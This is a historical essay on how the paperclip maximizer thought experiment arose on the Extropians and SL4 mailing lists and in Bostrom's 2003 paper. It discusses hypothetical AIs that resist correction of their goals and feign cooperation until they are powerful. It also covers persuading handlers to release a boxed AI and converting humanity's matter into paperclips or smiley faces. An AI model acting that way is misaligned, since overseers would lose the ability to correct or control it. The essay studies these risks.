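# Where the paperclip maximizer came from: mailing lists and Bostrom, 2001 to 2008

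## The idea, the mailing lists and the examples before paperclips

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. In the usual telling it is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Because mines, cities and human bodies all contain matter that could become paperclips or machinery for making them, the AI turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Writers on AI risk use the example to argue that an AI could destroy humanity without malice.

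The story rests on two premises. The first is that a very intelligent system can have any goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at predicting and steering the world, and no amount of that skill determines which goal it serves. Philosophers now call this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like perpendicular axes. The second premise is that almost any goal gives a system reason to take resources and to resist attempts to change it. A machine that wants paperclips can make more of them with more steel and energy. It also has reason to stop engineers from reprogramming it to want staplers, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

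The conclusion depends on both premises. If great intelligence brought good values with it, a superintelligence might still gather resources, but it would use them well. A paperclip maximizer would make many paperclips without doing harm if strange goals gave it no reason to gather resources.

Both ideas circulated before anyone attached them to paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became closely associated with the paperclip example, was an early opponent of the claim that intelligence can serve any goal.

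### The Extropians list and SL4

Much of the early discussion took place on two email lists. The Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind), launched the Extropians list in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the members, along with the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money preceded Bitcoin, were also members. The early subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private, so a forerunner of the paperclip story could exist in messages that outsiders have never read.

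Yudkowsky started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", as an offshoot, and *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky thought most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he wanted a place to discuss the most shocking ones. One early member recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that an important topic was whether AI with general, human-like abilities would be safe by default. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics.

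In July 2000, Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was nearly the opposite of its later one. MIRI (2024) writes that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality.

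### Yudkowsky's early view and how he gave it up

Yudkowsky, then nineteen, and Bostrom were already arguing about that assumption on the Extropians list in late 1998. Yudkowsky maintained that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, minds far smarter than ours will follow the reasoning and act on it. He conceded that humanity would have "a REAL problem" if they didn't, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a superintelligence might know what is good and still lack the motive to do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that placed a high value on human survival.

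Yudkowsky (1998), replying on 6 December, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if the designers valued human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for trillions of years, forbidden to upload their minds into computers or even to relieve their own boredom. Errors in the starting values would either cancel out or amplify, and he had no idea where they would lead if they amplified. He therefore wanted an AI that would look for correct answers, with no particular set of answers built in. Bostrom had added that, moral or not, people would want to make sure such machines were kind to them. Yudkowsky answered that we would "NOT want to make sure of that. It would be immoral", and compared it to torturing children to death.

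The worry in this exchange, that designers will write down a value too crudely, is close to the worry behind the paperclip maximizer. But in 1998 Yudkowsky took it as a reason to write down no values at all.

His confidence came from an argument of 1997, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed in order to reject it. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and every outcome has a utility of zero. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. The expected gain from building a superintelligence is then

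p × (gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

and the possibility of a meaningless universe drops out of the sum. One may therefore reason as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans and needs a superintelligence. Any mind that found the answer would be bound by it. Opponents who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity faced a dilemma: either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right, in which case it cannot be wrong to build the machine.

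By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the main flaw was that he had equated, without noticing, what people mean by "right" with a reason that would compel every possible mind. Dropping that assumption allows a case that the sum leaves out, in which no argument moves every possible mind but people still care a great deal whether they live or die. He recalls in *Could Anything Be Right?* that he had also believed even a perfectly empty mind would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running some particular computation, and an empty mind has no basis for choosing one.

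Yudkowsky gave up the belief in stages. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls realizing in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute. Yudkowsky set out to specify a fallback morality in case life had no meaning, and this began his work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that its designers have made reliably beneficial to humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design document that the Institute issued on 15 June, he wrote that for a year or two he had relied entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He now regarded it as only one of the possibilities.

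The complete break came after 2001, when Yudkowsky was still unsure, according to his *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The idea of an optimization process, his term for anything that narrows the future to a small range of outcomes, changed his mind. Human intelligence and natural selection both do this, as did an imaginary device in a science fiction story he was writing. An intelligent optimizer has a model that links possible actions to outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards something else. Yudkowsky realized that his own 1997 design would have killed everyone and filled space with generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". His *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates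 this realization to late 2002, and MIRI dates its own change of focus to around 2003.

Yudkowsky wrote the passage about 2001 in 2008, so the word "paperclips" in it does not show that he was using the example in 2001. He also warns that he is unsure of the order of these events, and even of the years. The 1998 message and the 2001 document are more reliable, and they fit the general outline of his recollections.

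*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a later blog post, defends the view he abandoned. It argues that if there are objective moral truths, a mind vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. The post compares the paperclip maximizer to a man who always prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day, and argues that such a man is not fully rational. The natural reply is Bostrom's point from 1998 that a mind may recognise what is good without caring about it. The dispute is over whether full rationality includes caring about the right things. Even if it does, a machine could be dangerously good at planning without being fully rational.

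### The forerunners of 2001 and 2002

While Yudkowsky was still changing his mind, he and Bostrom were both writing about machines that consume the solar system. In *Existential Risks*, a paper whose first version dates from 2001, Bostrom (2002) surveyed disasters that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked the sudden ones roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He wrote that designers might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". In his example, people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into "a giant calculating device", killing the person who asked.

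A supergoal, or top goal, is what a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is a means to it. A mathematician who asks for a proof has reasons for wanting it, such as curiosity, a career or some use for the theorem, and those reasons limit what the proof is worth. A machine whose top goal is the proof lacks those reasons, so it also lacks the limits. More computing power improves its chances of finding the proof, so turning all matter, including the mathematician, into computing hardware can become a subgoal.

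For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9", a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. Version 1.0 replaced the drafts in June 2001, so the reference probably dates from about the middle of that year or earlier. The finished document treats the same scenario more fully, under the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". An AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved in 2001, converts the solar system into computronium, matter arranged purely for computing, "exterminating humanity along the way". Yudkowsky described failures of this type as among those people asked about most often. His glossary credits this version to Marvin Minsky, from memory and without a date.

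He saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, an AI with good top goals might take on the problem because somebody had asked, and fail to foresee what its plan would do to people. This did not worry him much. He thought a rough check on how many grams of matter an action affects would show the AI when to think harder. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to turn up in the laboratory first, and thought an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also notice that destroying it was unfriendly.

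Alternatively, the designers might make the proof itself the AI's top goal, which is the error in Bostrom's example. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought subtler forms of the mistake were common among people who wanted to control AIs. They valued something as a means but proposed to build it into the machine as an end, hoping to close loopholes. His reassurance here depends entirely on competent designers, because greater intelligence corrects a failure of foresight but only makes a machine with the wrong top goal better at pursuing it.

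*Creating Friendly AI* also contains most of the premise about resources and resistance to change. Yudkowsky called a subgoal "convergent" if it turns up under many different top goals. His examples include self-enhancement, preserving the current top goal, and turning human bodies into computronium. A machine whose goals give no weight to the solar system as it is might convert all of it for a minute extra gain. He noted that a machine whose top goal is to end its own existence will not try to survive, and that a machine with a goal it can complete has no reason to continue afterwards. He did not think that convergent subgoals were a "killer problem", since they could not override the top goals of a well-designed AI. He saw them mainly as a forecast of what a badly designed AI would do.

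The image closest to the paperclips comes in a discussion of wishes. In tales about djinns, the servant twists an order out of spite, while in some tales about golems it obeys without understanding and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper (a detail Yudkowsky took from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*). Yudkowsky remarked that people who decide to cross a street do not worry that they will "turn the whole Universe into crossable streets". Like the paperclip scenario, this describes a universe filled with one dull product, but he meant it as an absurdity. People understand their own wishes in context, and he hoped to build an AI that would do the same.

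The calculating device and the Riemann catastrophe have nearly every element of the paperclip story: a single top goal, no ill will, and the conversion of everything within reach, including people. But each starts from a task that somebody wanted done, so a reader can blame the disaster on a misunderstanding and conclude that the cure is clearer instructions, or a machine that grasps what people mean. A great mind might also plausibly care about proving a famous conjecture, so the Riemann example hardly tests the belief that intelligence brings sensible goals. Paperclips, which appear in Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 and Bostrom's conference paper of the same year, represent a pointless goal, and anyone who holds Yudkowsky's 1998 view will object at once that no superintelligence would want such a thing.

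The examples also differ in whether the machine could ever stop. A proof is the kind of goal Yudkowsky listed as an exception, because the AI has no further use for the solar system once it has found the proof. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible never reaches that point, because it can always make another.

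## The two texts of 2003: Yudkowsky's message and Bostrom's paper

### Yudkowsky's message of 11 March 2003

The earliest known text about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, which mentions them in half a sentence. Yudkowsky had been writing about a class of hostile AIs, and somebody had evidently attributed reassuring qualities to them. He replied that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of those qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips".

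In his next sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that the impression that a machine spending all its intelligence on paperclips is extremely stupid "relies on our full moral architectures". The machine is brilliant at achieving its aim. People call it stupid because they find the aim worthless, a judgment that draws on everything else they care about. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry from LessWrong, the group blog that later took over Yudkowsky's posts, expands on the same thought. It explains that a life of making paperclips would be stupid for a human because it would sacrifice life, love and variety, but the machine has no such values to sacrifice. Yudkowsky's 2003 sentence directly contradicts his 1998 view that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see which goals were worth having.

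In a follow-up he named AIXI-tl as a system of this kind, calling it "superhumanly effectual" but also permanently hostile and without sentience. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out, under a slightly different name, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent receives observations and numerical rewards, weighs every computable explanation of them, and takes the action that promises the most total reward. No computer could run AIXI, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which in each round tries all programs up to length l, for time t each, and acts on the best result.

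Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the computing time as of the order t × 2^l. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, so AIXI-tl is superhuman only in theory. But its definition is complete. Yudkowsky valued AIXI as an "acid test" for people's intuitions about AI, because nobody can defend a fully defined system by appealing to features it will have later. AIXI-tl consists of a search, a way of predicting and a number to maximize, none of which would make it kind or easily bored. If people control its rewards, it has reason to take that control away from them. Yudkowsky's claim that it would be nonsentient is harder to check, since some of the programs it tries out might simulate minds.

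The mathematics of maximizing a quantity changes little if that quantity is a count of paperclips. One contributor in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of emails about AI with general, human-like abilities, pointed out that one can treat any definition of intelligence as "the maximization of a certain quantity" in roughly the same way, whatever the quantity is.

Yudkowsky did not explain how the machine came to have paperclips as its goal. A 2003 email he wrote to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building a system called Novamente, gives some idea of what he thought could go wrong. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and therefore builds a perfectly selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it gains by cooperating, so it appears to be learning good behaviour. Once it is far more intelligent than the programmer, it works out that it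 would gain more by turning people into computing hardware. It offers to design a much improved antibiotic if the programmer will let it experiment with proteins, and a year later "the solar system is pure computronium".

In the same email Yudkowsky claimed more generally that a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information far too long to arise by chance. Its makers would have to copy the string from human beings or obtain it by repeating human evolution almost exactly. If he was right, an AI built without the string would almost certainly pursue a goal that people consider worthless, and paperclips could stand for any such goal. He conceded that this conclusion came from unpublished theory that would take at least a book to explain. Goertzel agreed that the problem was deep but did not think Yudkowsky had shown that an AI had no real chance of turning out moral by accident.

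An earlier use of the paperclip example may still turn up, since the searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives that found none were incomplete. One search dated the first mention of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, but it missed Yudkowsky's February 2004 message *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, which mentions "making lots of paperclips".

### Bostrom's arbitrary goal

Later in 2003, Bostrom discussed the paperclips more fully in a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He asked what goals a superintelligence should have and whether people should hurry to build one. He called the paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

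Bostrom began with eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. For example, it might be the last invention people need to make, and it might arrive within days of the first AI with roughly human abilities. The paperclips come under the seventh, that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". Humans are rarely willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to rebel. He then wrote that it could just as well have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter this goal.

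In this passage, Bostrom used the willing servant and the paperclip maker to illustrate the mistake of imagining a human being in the machine's place, and he described no disaster. Somebody who makes that mistake might expect every superintelligence to resent its orders, or to tire of paperclips and look for something better to do. Bostrom wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have arbitrary goals, but he did not try to prove it. A reader who thinks great intelligence brings good values will find no argument here to change their mind.

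Bostrom argued that if moral questions have answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence would find them more accurately than people could. It could also estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had better memory and more intelligence and had thought about it for a very long time. Its designers would then not need to spell out a goal in every detail, since it could help them work out what they meant, and clumsy wording would do less damage.

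This solves the paperclip problem only if the machine already has the goal of doing what people mean. A paperclip maximizer could understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips and would still keep making them. Bostrom therefore thought that "our entire future may hinge" on the choice of the top goal.

Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful and quite possibly unrivalled, able to kill other agents, win them over or block their attempts to interfere. Even if it were confined to an isolated computer with only a text connection, it might persuade its handlers to release it. His preliminary evidence was Yudkowsky's 2002 "AI Box Experiment", a role-play in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and tried to persuade another person to let it out. A game between two people is weak evidence about a real superintelligence, though a superintelligence should be more persuasive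 than a human player.

### Why the machine would keep its goal

Between his two mentions of paperclips, Bostrom explains why a superintelligence whose top goal is X would not choose to turn itself into a system that wants Y instead.

1. It judges each of its options by the consequences for the goals it has at that moment.
2. Changing its top goal is one of the options, so it judges the change by X.
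3. After the change it would work for Y, which would normally make X less likely.
4. By the standard of X the change is therefore a bad option, and a rational system will not choose it.

The system's choice does not depend on how well it would do at Y, or on how worthwhile Y is, because it does not want Y when it makes the choice. Bostrom called the point "elementary" and illustrated it with friendship. Someone who is trying to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend cares about you and therefore wants to go on caring about you.

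Bostrom meant this as reassurance, since it implies that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. But the argument also works for other values of X. A paperclip maximizer that considered becoming friendly would foresee fewer paperclips and decide against it. The same reasoning explains why it would resist other people's attempts to change its goal, which Bostrom's first paperclip passage left unexplained.

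The argument has limits, and Bostrom's wording allows for some of them. He wrote that changing one's own top goal is "generally" irrational, and that a friendly system would not "deliberately" do it. A system could still lose its goal through a fault or a mistake in rewriting its own code. In odd cases, giving up a goal could also serve it. If a powerful rival credibly promised to build more paperclips than the machine ever could, on condition that the machine stopped wanting them, the machine would have reason to accept, and step 3 would fail.

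He also limited the argument to systems with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". Humans have competing drives that vary with their state, and may have no top goal, so a person can decide to become somebody with different aims without inconsistency. Whether an AI has a single top goal or competing drives depends on how people build it. Bostrom recommended the single top goal because it would keep a friendly machine friendly. But it would also make a mistake permanent, because a machine given the wrong top goal would have no competing drives that might soften the result or lead it to reconsider.

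### The programmers' mistake, and the case for haste

Bostrom returns to the paperclips near the end of the paper, where he weighs the risks of superintelligence against its benefits. He describes two ways its makers might fail to give it the supergoal of philanthropy. They might decide to build a machine that serves only themselves. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing the goal system that could produce a superintelligence whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips. It would then start turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

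Earlier in the paper, Bostrom used the example to show that a strange goal was possible, whatever its origin. Here he uses it to show how much harm an honest mistake could do, which depends on the argument that the machine would keep its goals. Programmers can normally correct a bad design once they see what it does, but this machine would resist any correction and would probably succeed.

Bostrom thought a mistake could also be harder to recognise. The superintelligence might create a state of affairs that we would now call desirable but that is in fact a "false utopia", in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. He warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". A false utopia would be a less obvious failure than a planet of paperclip factories, because it might satisfy its designers and look like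 a success to anyone who judged it by their plans.

Bostrom's main recommendation was to make friendliness the machine's top goal. He left open exactly what friendliness means and how the machine should divide its goodwill, but argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so including everybody would matter more than haggling over the proportions.

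Despite the paperclip example, Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". A friendly one could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. He also thought that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence if it was possible, so humanity would have to take the risk at some point. But people could influence the order in which dangerous technologies arrived. His example of another danger was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could protect humanity from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both.

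Simple arithmetic shows what this depends on. Let s be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first, and a friendly one removes the other danger entirely, the chance of survival is

1 − s

and if nanotechnology comes first it is

(1 − n) × (1 − s)

which is smaller. But this treats s as the same in both cases, and the years of waiting might teach people how to avoid the paperclip mistake. Suppose that n is 10% and that s is 30% if people hurry. Delay then gives the better chance if it brings s below about 22%. Bostrom's "great care" and "as soon as possible" pull against each other here, and he did not estimate how much safety extra time would buy.

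### Publication and credits

Bostrom presented the paper at the 15th International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany, which ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. It is on pages 12 to 17 of the second volume of the proceedings, *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*. An archived copy of his homepage from 29 July does not list the paper, but one from 5 August does, so he put it online around when the conference ended. The paper came out again in 2006, and in 2009 the philosopher Susan Schneider included it in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, on pages 277 to 284.

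Bostrom describes the web text as "slightly revised", so the sentences about paperclips may differ slightly in the printed proceedings. Those sentences are identical on his web page and in his PDF. The conference took place more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, but speakers usually submit papers well in advance, so Bostrom could have written his before or after March.

Bostrom's paper lists ten references, two of them by Yudkowsky. He cites the "AI Box Experiment" on whether a confined AI could talk its way out, and *Creating Friendly AI* on friendliness as a top goal. He credits nobody for the paperclips. He may have invented the example himself, or he may have picked it up in conversation and thought it too slight to need a footnote. People still dispute who had the idea first.

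### How the two texts differ from the popular version

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both describe an enormous intelligence with a goal that no person would choose to live for, and neither sets a point at which the machine would have enough. They use the idea for different purposes. Yudkowsky was writing about what a hostile AI would be like and whether anyone should find its qualities comforting. He did not write about factories spreading through space or a machine defending its goal. Those parts of the familiar story come from Bostrom, who did not discuss why the goal seems stupid to us.

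Nobody tells the AI to make paperclips in either text. In the popular version somebody does, and the AI obeys too well. According to LessWrong's entry, many people have understood the example this way. Yudkowsky gives no history for his machine. Bostrom says that his machine's programmers made a mistake, but he does not say what it was or that they wanted paperclips. His sentence would fit programmers who wrote down the wrong goal, or who built a goal system that developed in a way they had not foreseen.

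Two passages by Bostrom may explain why readers assumed that someone ordered the machine to make paperclips. His warning about wishes comes two sentences after the paperclip factories, although it follows more directly from the false utopia. In his earlier example of the giant calculating device, people do give the machine its task. The popular version combines that plot with the paperclips.

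## From SL4 to Overcoming Bias: how the example was used up to 2008

### Smiling mannequins

Bostrom blamed his paperclip maximizer on a mistake by its programmers but did not say what the mistake was. Eleven weeks after his own message of March 2003, Yudkowsky used SL4 to attack a real proposal that he thought would produce something equally worthless. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, had made the proposal in his 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines", which called for AIs with "unconditional love for all humans". Fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system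 learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward.

On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would meet the goal of Hibbard's machine. Hibbard wanted happy people, but his machine would pursue the signs of happiness, and a tiny model of a smiling person could show those signs with far less matter. Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried, so its designers would discover the problem too late.

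Hibbard replied the next day that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world and would learn that happiness goes with family life, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies start by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into a rich attachment to their mothers. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

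The comparison has a weak point, because a husband has many desires besides pleasure in his wife's voice, and those other desires make the doll repellent to him. The machine might know everything Hibbard says about family life and still use that knowledge only to work out which arrangement of matter brings the most reward. But Hibbard was right that the objection applies to any goal that designers define by something a machine can observe. He thought the Singularity Institute's guidelines avoided it only by leaving their value words undefined, which let designers interpret them however they liked.

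### Paperclips as an easy case, 2004

By one later account, members of SL4 were treating the paperclip maximizer as an established example by June 2004. It was familiar at least four months earlier. On 15 February, Yudkowsky and another member, Keith Henson, discussed whether a mind spread over astronomical distances could keep a single purpose while its parts learned different things. Yudkowsky gave a machine that turns everything in sight into paperclips as an easy case. Its distant parts could learn all they needed without coming into conflict, he argued, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

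Henson suspected that the machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It could switch to plastic, then to report covers because they hold papers better, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding papers together, as a stationery manufacturer would. The machine's goal is paperclips themselves, so learning that report covers work better gives it no reason to make them.

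Henson's other objection, that even AIs with identical goals would act on different information, was harder to answer. He imagined one AI in each of two galaxies on course for a collision, both trying to steer clear but dodging the same way, like people on a pavement. Yudkowsky suggested that each could keep a copy of a simple "reference mind", give it only the facts available to both, and follow the joint plan it produced. The copies would agree because they had the same inputs, but each AI would have to ignore some of what it knew when making the joint plan. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a Friendly AI could stay stable over such distances, and the paperclip example let him discuss stability without settling what is good.

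In June, Yudkowsky's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) announced an essay on what a Friendly AI should do once built. The essay, now called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky explained the idea through a man called Fred. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want anyone to build an AI that "tiled the solar system with paperclips".

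Yudkowsky gave no argument for this claim about Fred because he expected every reader to accept it. He had used paperclips on the Extropians list in 2003 to describe a hostile AI, but here he used them as an example of an outcome that everybody would reject, including people who could not yet understand the question.

The essay gives several other examples of an AI filling the solar system with something pointless. An AI that people reward with a button might fill it with ever-larger numbers for its total reward. One that learned from pictures of smiling people would cover it with "tiny molecular smiley faces". These had replaced the mannequins by 2004. When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI, Yudkowsky answered that tiny copies of the Qur'an would cover the solar system. He thought the outcome would be the same with well-meaning university researchers, who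 were far more likely to build one first.

All these examples support the claim that what the designers want makes no difference until somebody solves the technical problem of giving a machine a goal. Yudkowsky thought that people careless enough to choose a foolish goal would usually also fail to install it, so the AI that learned from smiles would not even force everyone to be happy. He considered arguments about which moral principles to choose so premature that he required SL4 members to donate to the Institute if they wanted to speculate about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would turn out to be. The rates ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

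### One set of pictures, two ways to sort them

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard agreed that the new theory was less ambiguous than the Institute's earlier guidelines but thought it still gave too little weight to politics. The dispute over smiles resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Yudkowsky told Hibbard that AIXI would have been a mathematically clearer example of a similar problem, but that explaining it would have taken far too much space.

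Yudkowsky compared the proposal to a story about the US Army, which he told at more length in his August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source for the story, and he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact".

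Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using such a network. He argued that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any human does, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary training set in an email that Hibbard answered on 15 June. The set contains three pictures of smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets 18 new things, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. At least two rules fit all the training data.

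| What the AI meets | Rule the designers meant | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles in training | plus | plus |
| 12 animals and vehicles in training | minus | minus |
| 2 new human smiles | plus | plus |
| 3 tiny smiley faces | minus | plus |
| 13 other new things (animals, boats, galaxies, tiny factories) | minus | minus |

The AI can easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, since the two images consist of different pixels. To classify them, it must also decide whether the difference matters, which it can't learn from the pictures alone. The designers' rule depends on what they care about, which their labels only partly reveal. The training set included no smiley faces, so the labels contain no information about how to classify them.

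Far more than two options are logically possible. Each of the 18 new things could be a plus or a minus, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways of sorting them, all of which fit the 15 labels. *Magical Categories* does the calculation for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into two groups. Each label rules out half of the remaining divisions, so labels alone would identify the right one only after somebody had labelled every possible image.

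A learner that can learn from fewer examples must already favour some patterns over others, a tendency known as inductive bias. The calculation applies equally to dogs, which machines do learn to recognise, so it does not show that learning human categories is hopeless. The danger is that an AI's bias may match ours on everything in the training set but differ on things the AI can make only once it is powerful.

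Hibbard was unpersuaded. He wrote that it was inconsistent to assume a machine could be intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human, and that one can prove anything from inconsistent assumptions. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. He accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" described the task better than "recognize". But humans largely agree about what counts as a human, and he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn their classification if its reward for learning depended on agreeing with them.

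Hibbard had already put this into a revised proposal in 2004, in which the machine learns what happiness is from people's agreement, and that understanding of happiness is then used to train everything else. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, because the machine would now produce "tiny molecular speakers" chirping that it had done a good job.

By this point Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed about what the machine would be able to perceive, but not about whether a machine that knew how people classify smiley faces would adopt that classification as its own goal. Hibbard's answer works if "agreeing with humans" means agreeing with what they really think, but he did not explain how to give a machine that goal rather than the goal of receiving signs of agreement. Yudkowsky showed that the training pictures allow the bad rule, but not how likely a learner is to choose it,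 so his repeated statement that the AI *would* fill space with smiley faces goes further than the example supports.

Yudkowsky added a note on Hibbard's objection, and the chapter came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In the chapter's best-known sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". LessWrong places this sentence at the head of its entry on the paperclip maximizer. It summarizes the premise about resources without specifying what the atoms would be used for, so it applies equally to paperclips, smiley faces and computing hardware.

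### The blog posts of 2008

From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on which Robin Hanson was another main author. These posts are now on LessWrong under their original dates, which are earlier than the site itself. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, its domain name was registered on 10 December 2008, and the site opened the following year with copies of the older posts. The comments can be much later than the posts. *Magical Categories*, for example, does not mention paperclips, but a commenter below it does.

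In that post Yudkowsky drew a general lesson from the dispute with Hibbard. He used the name "fallacy of magical categories" for the assumption that a short word such as "smile" or "good" will convey to a machine everything its designers mean by it. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, but Yudkowsky argued that this was because Hibbard knew what he wanted the AI to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting works of art, a person might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

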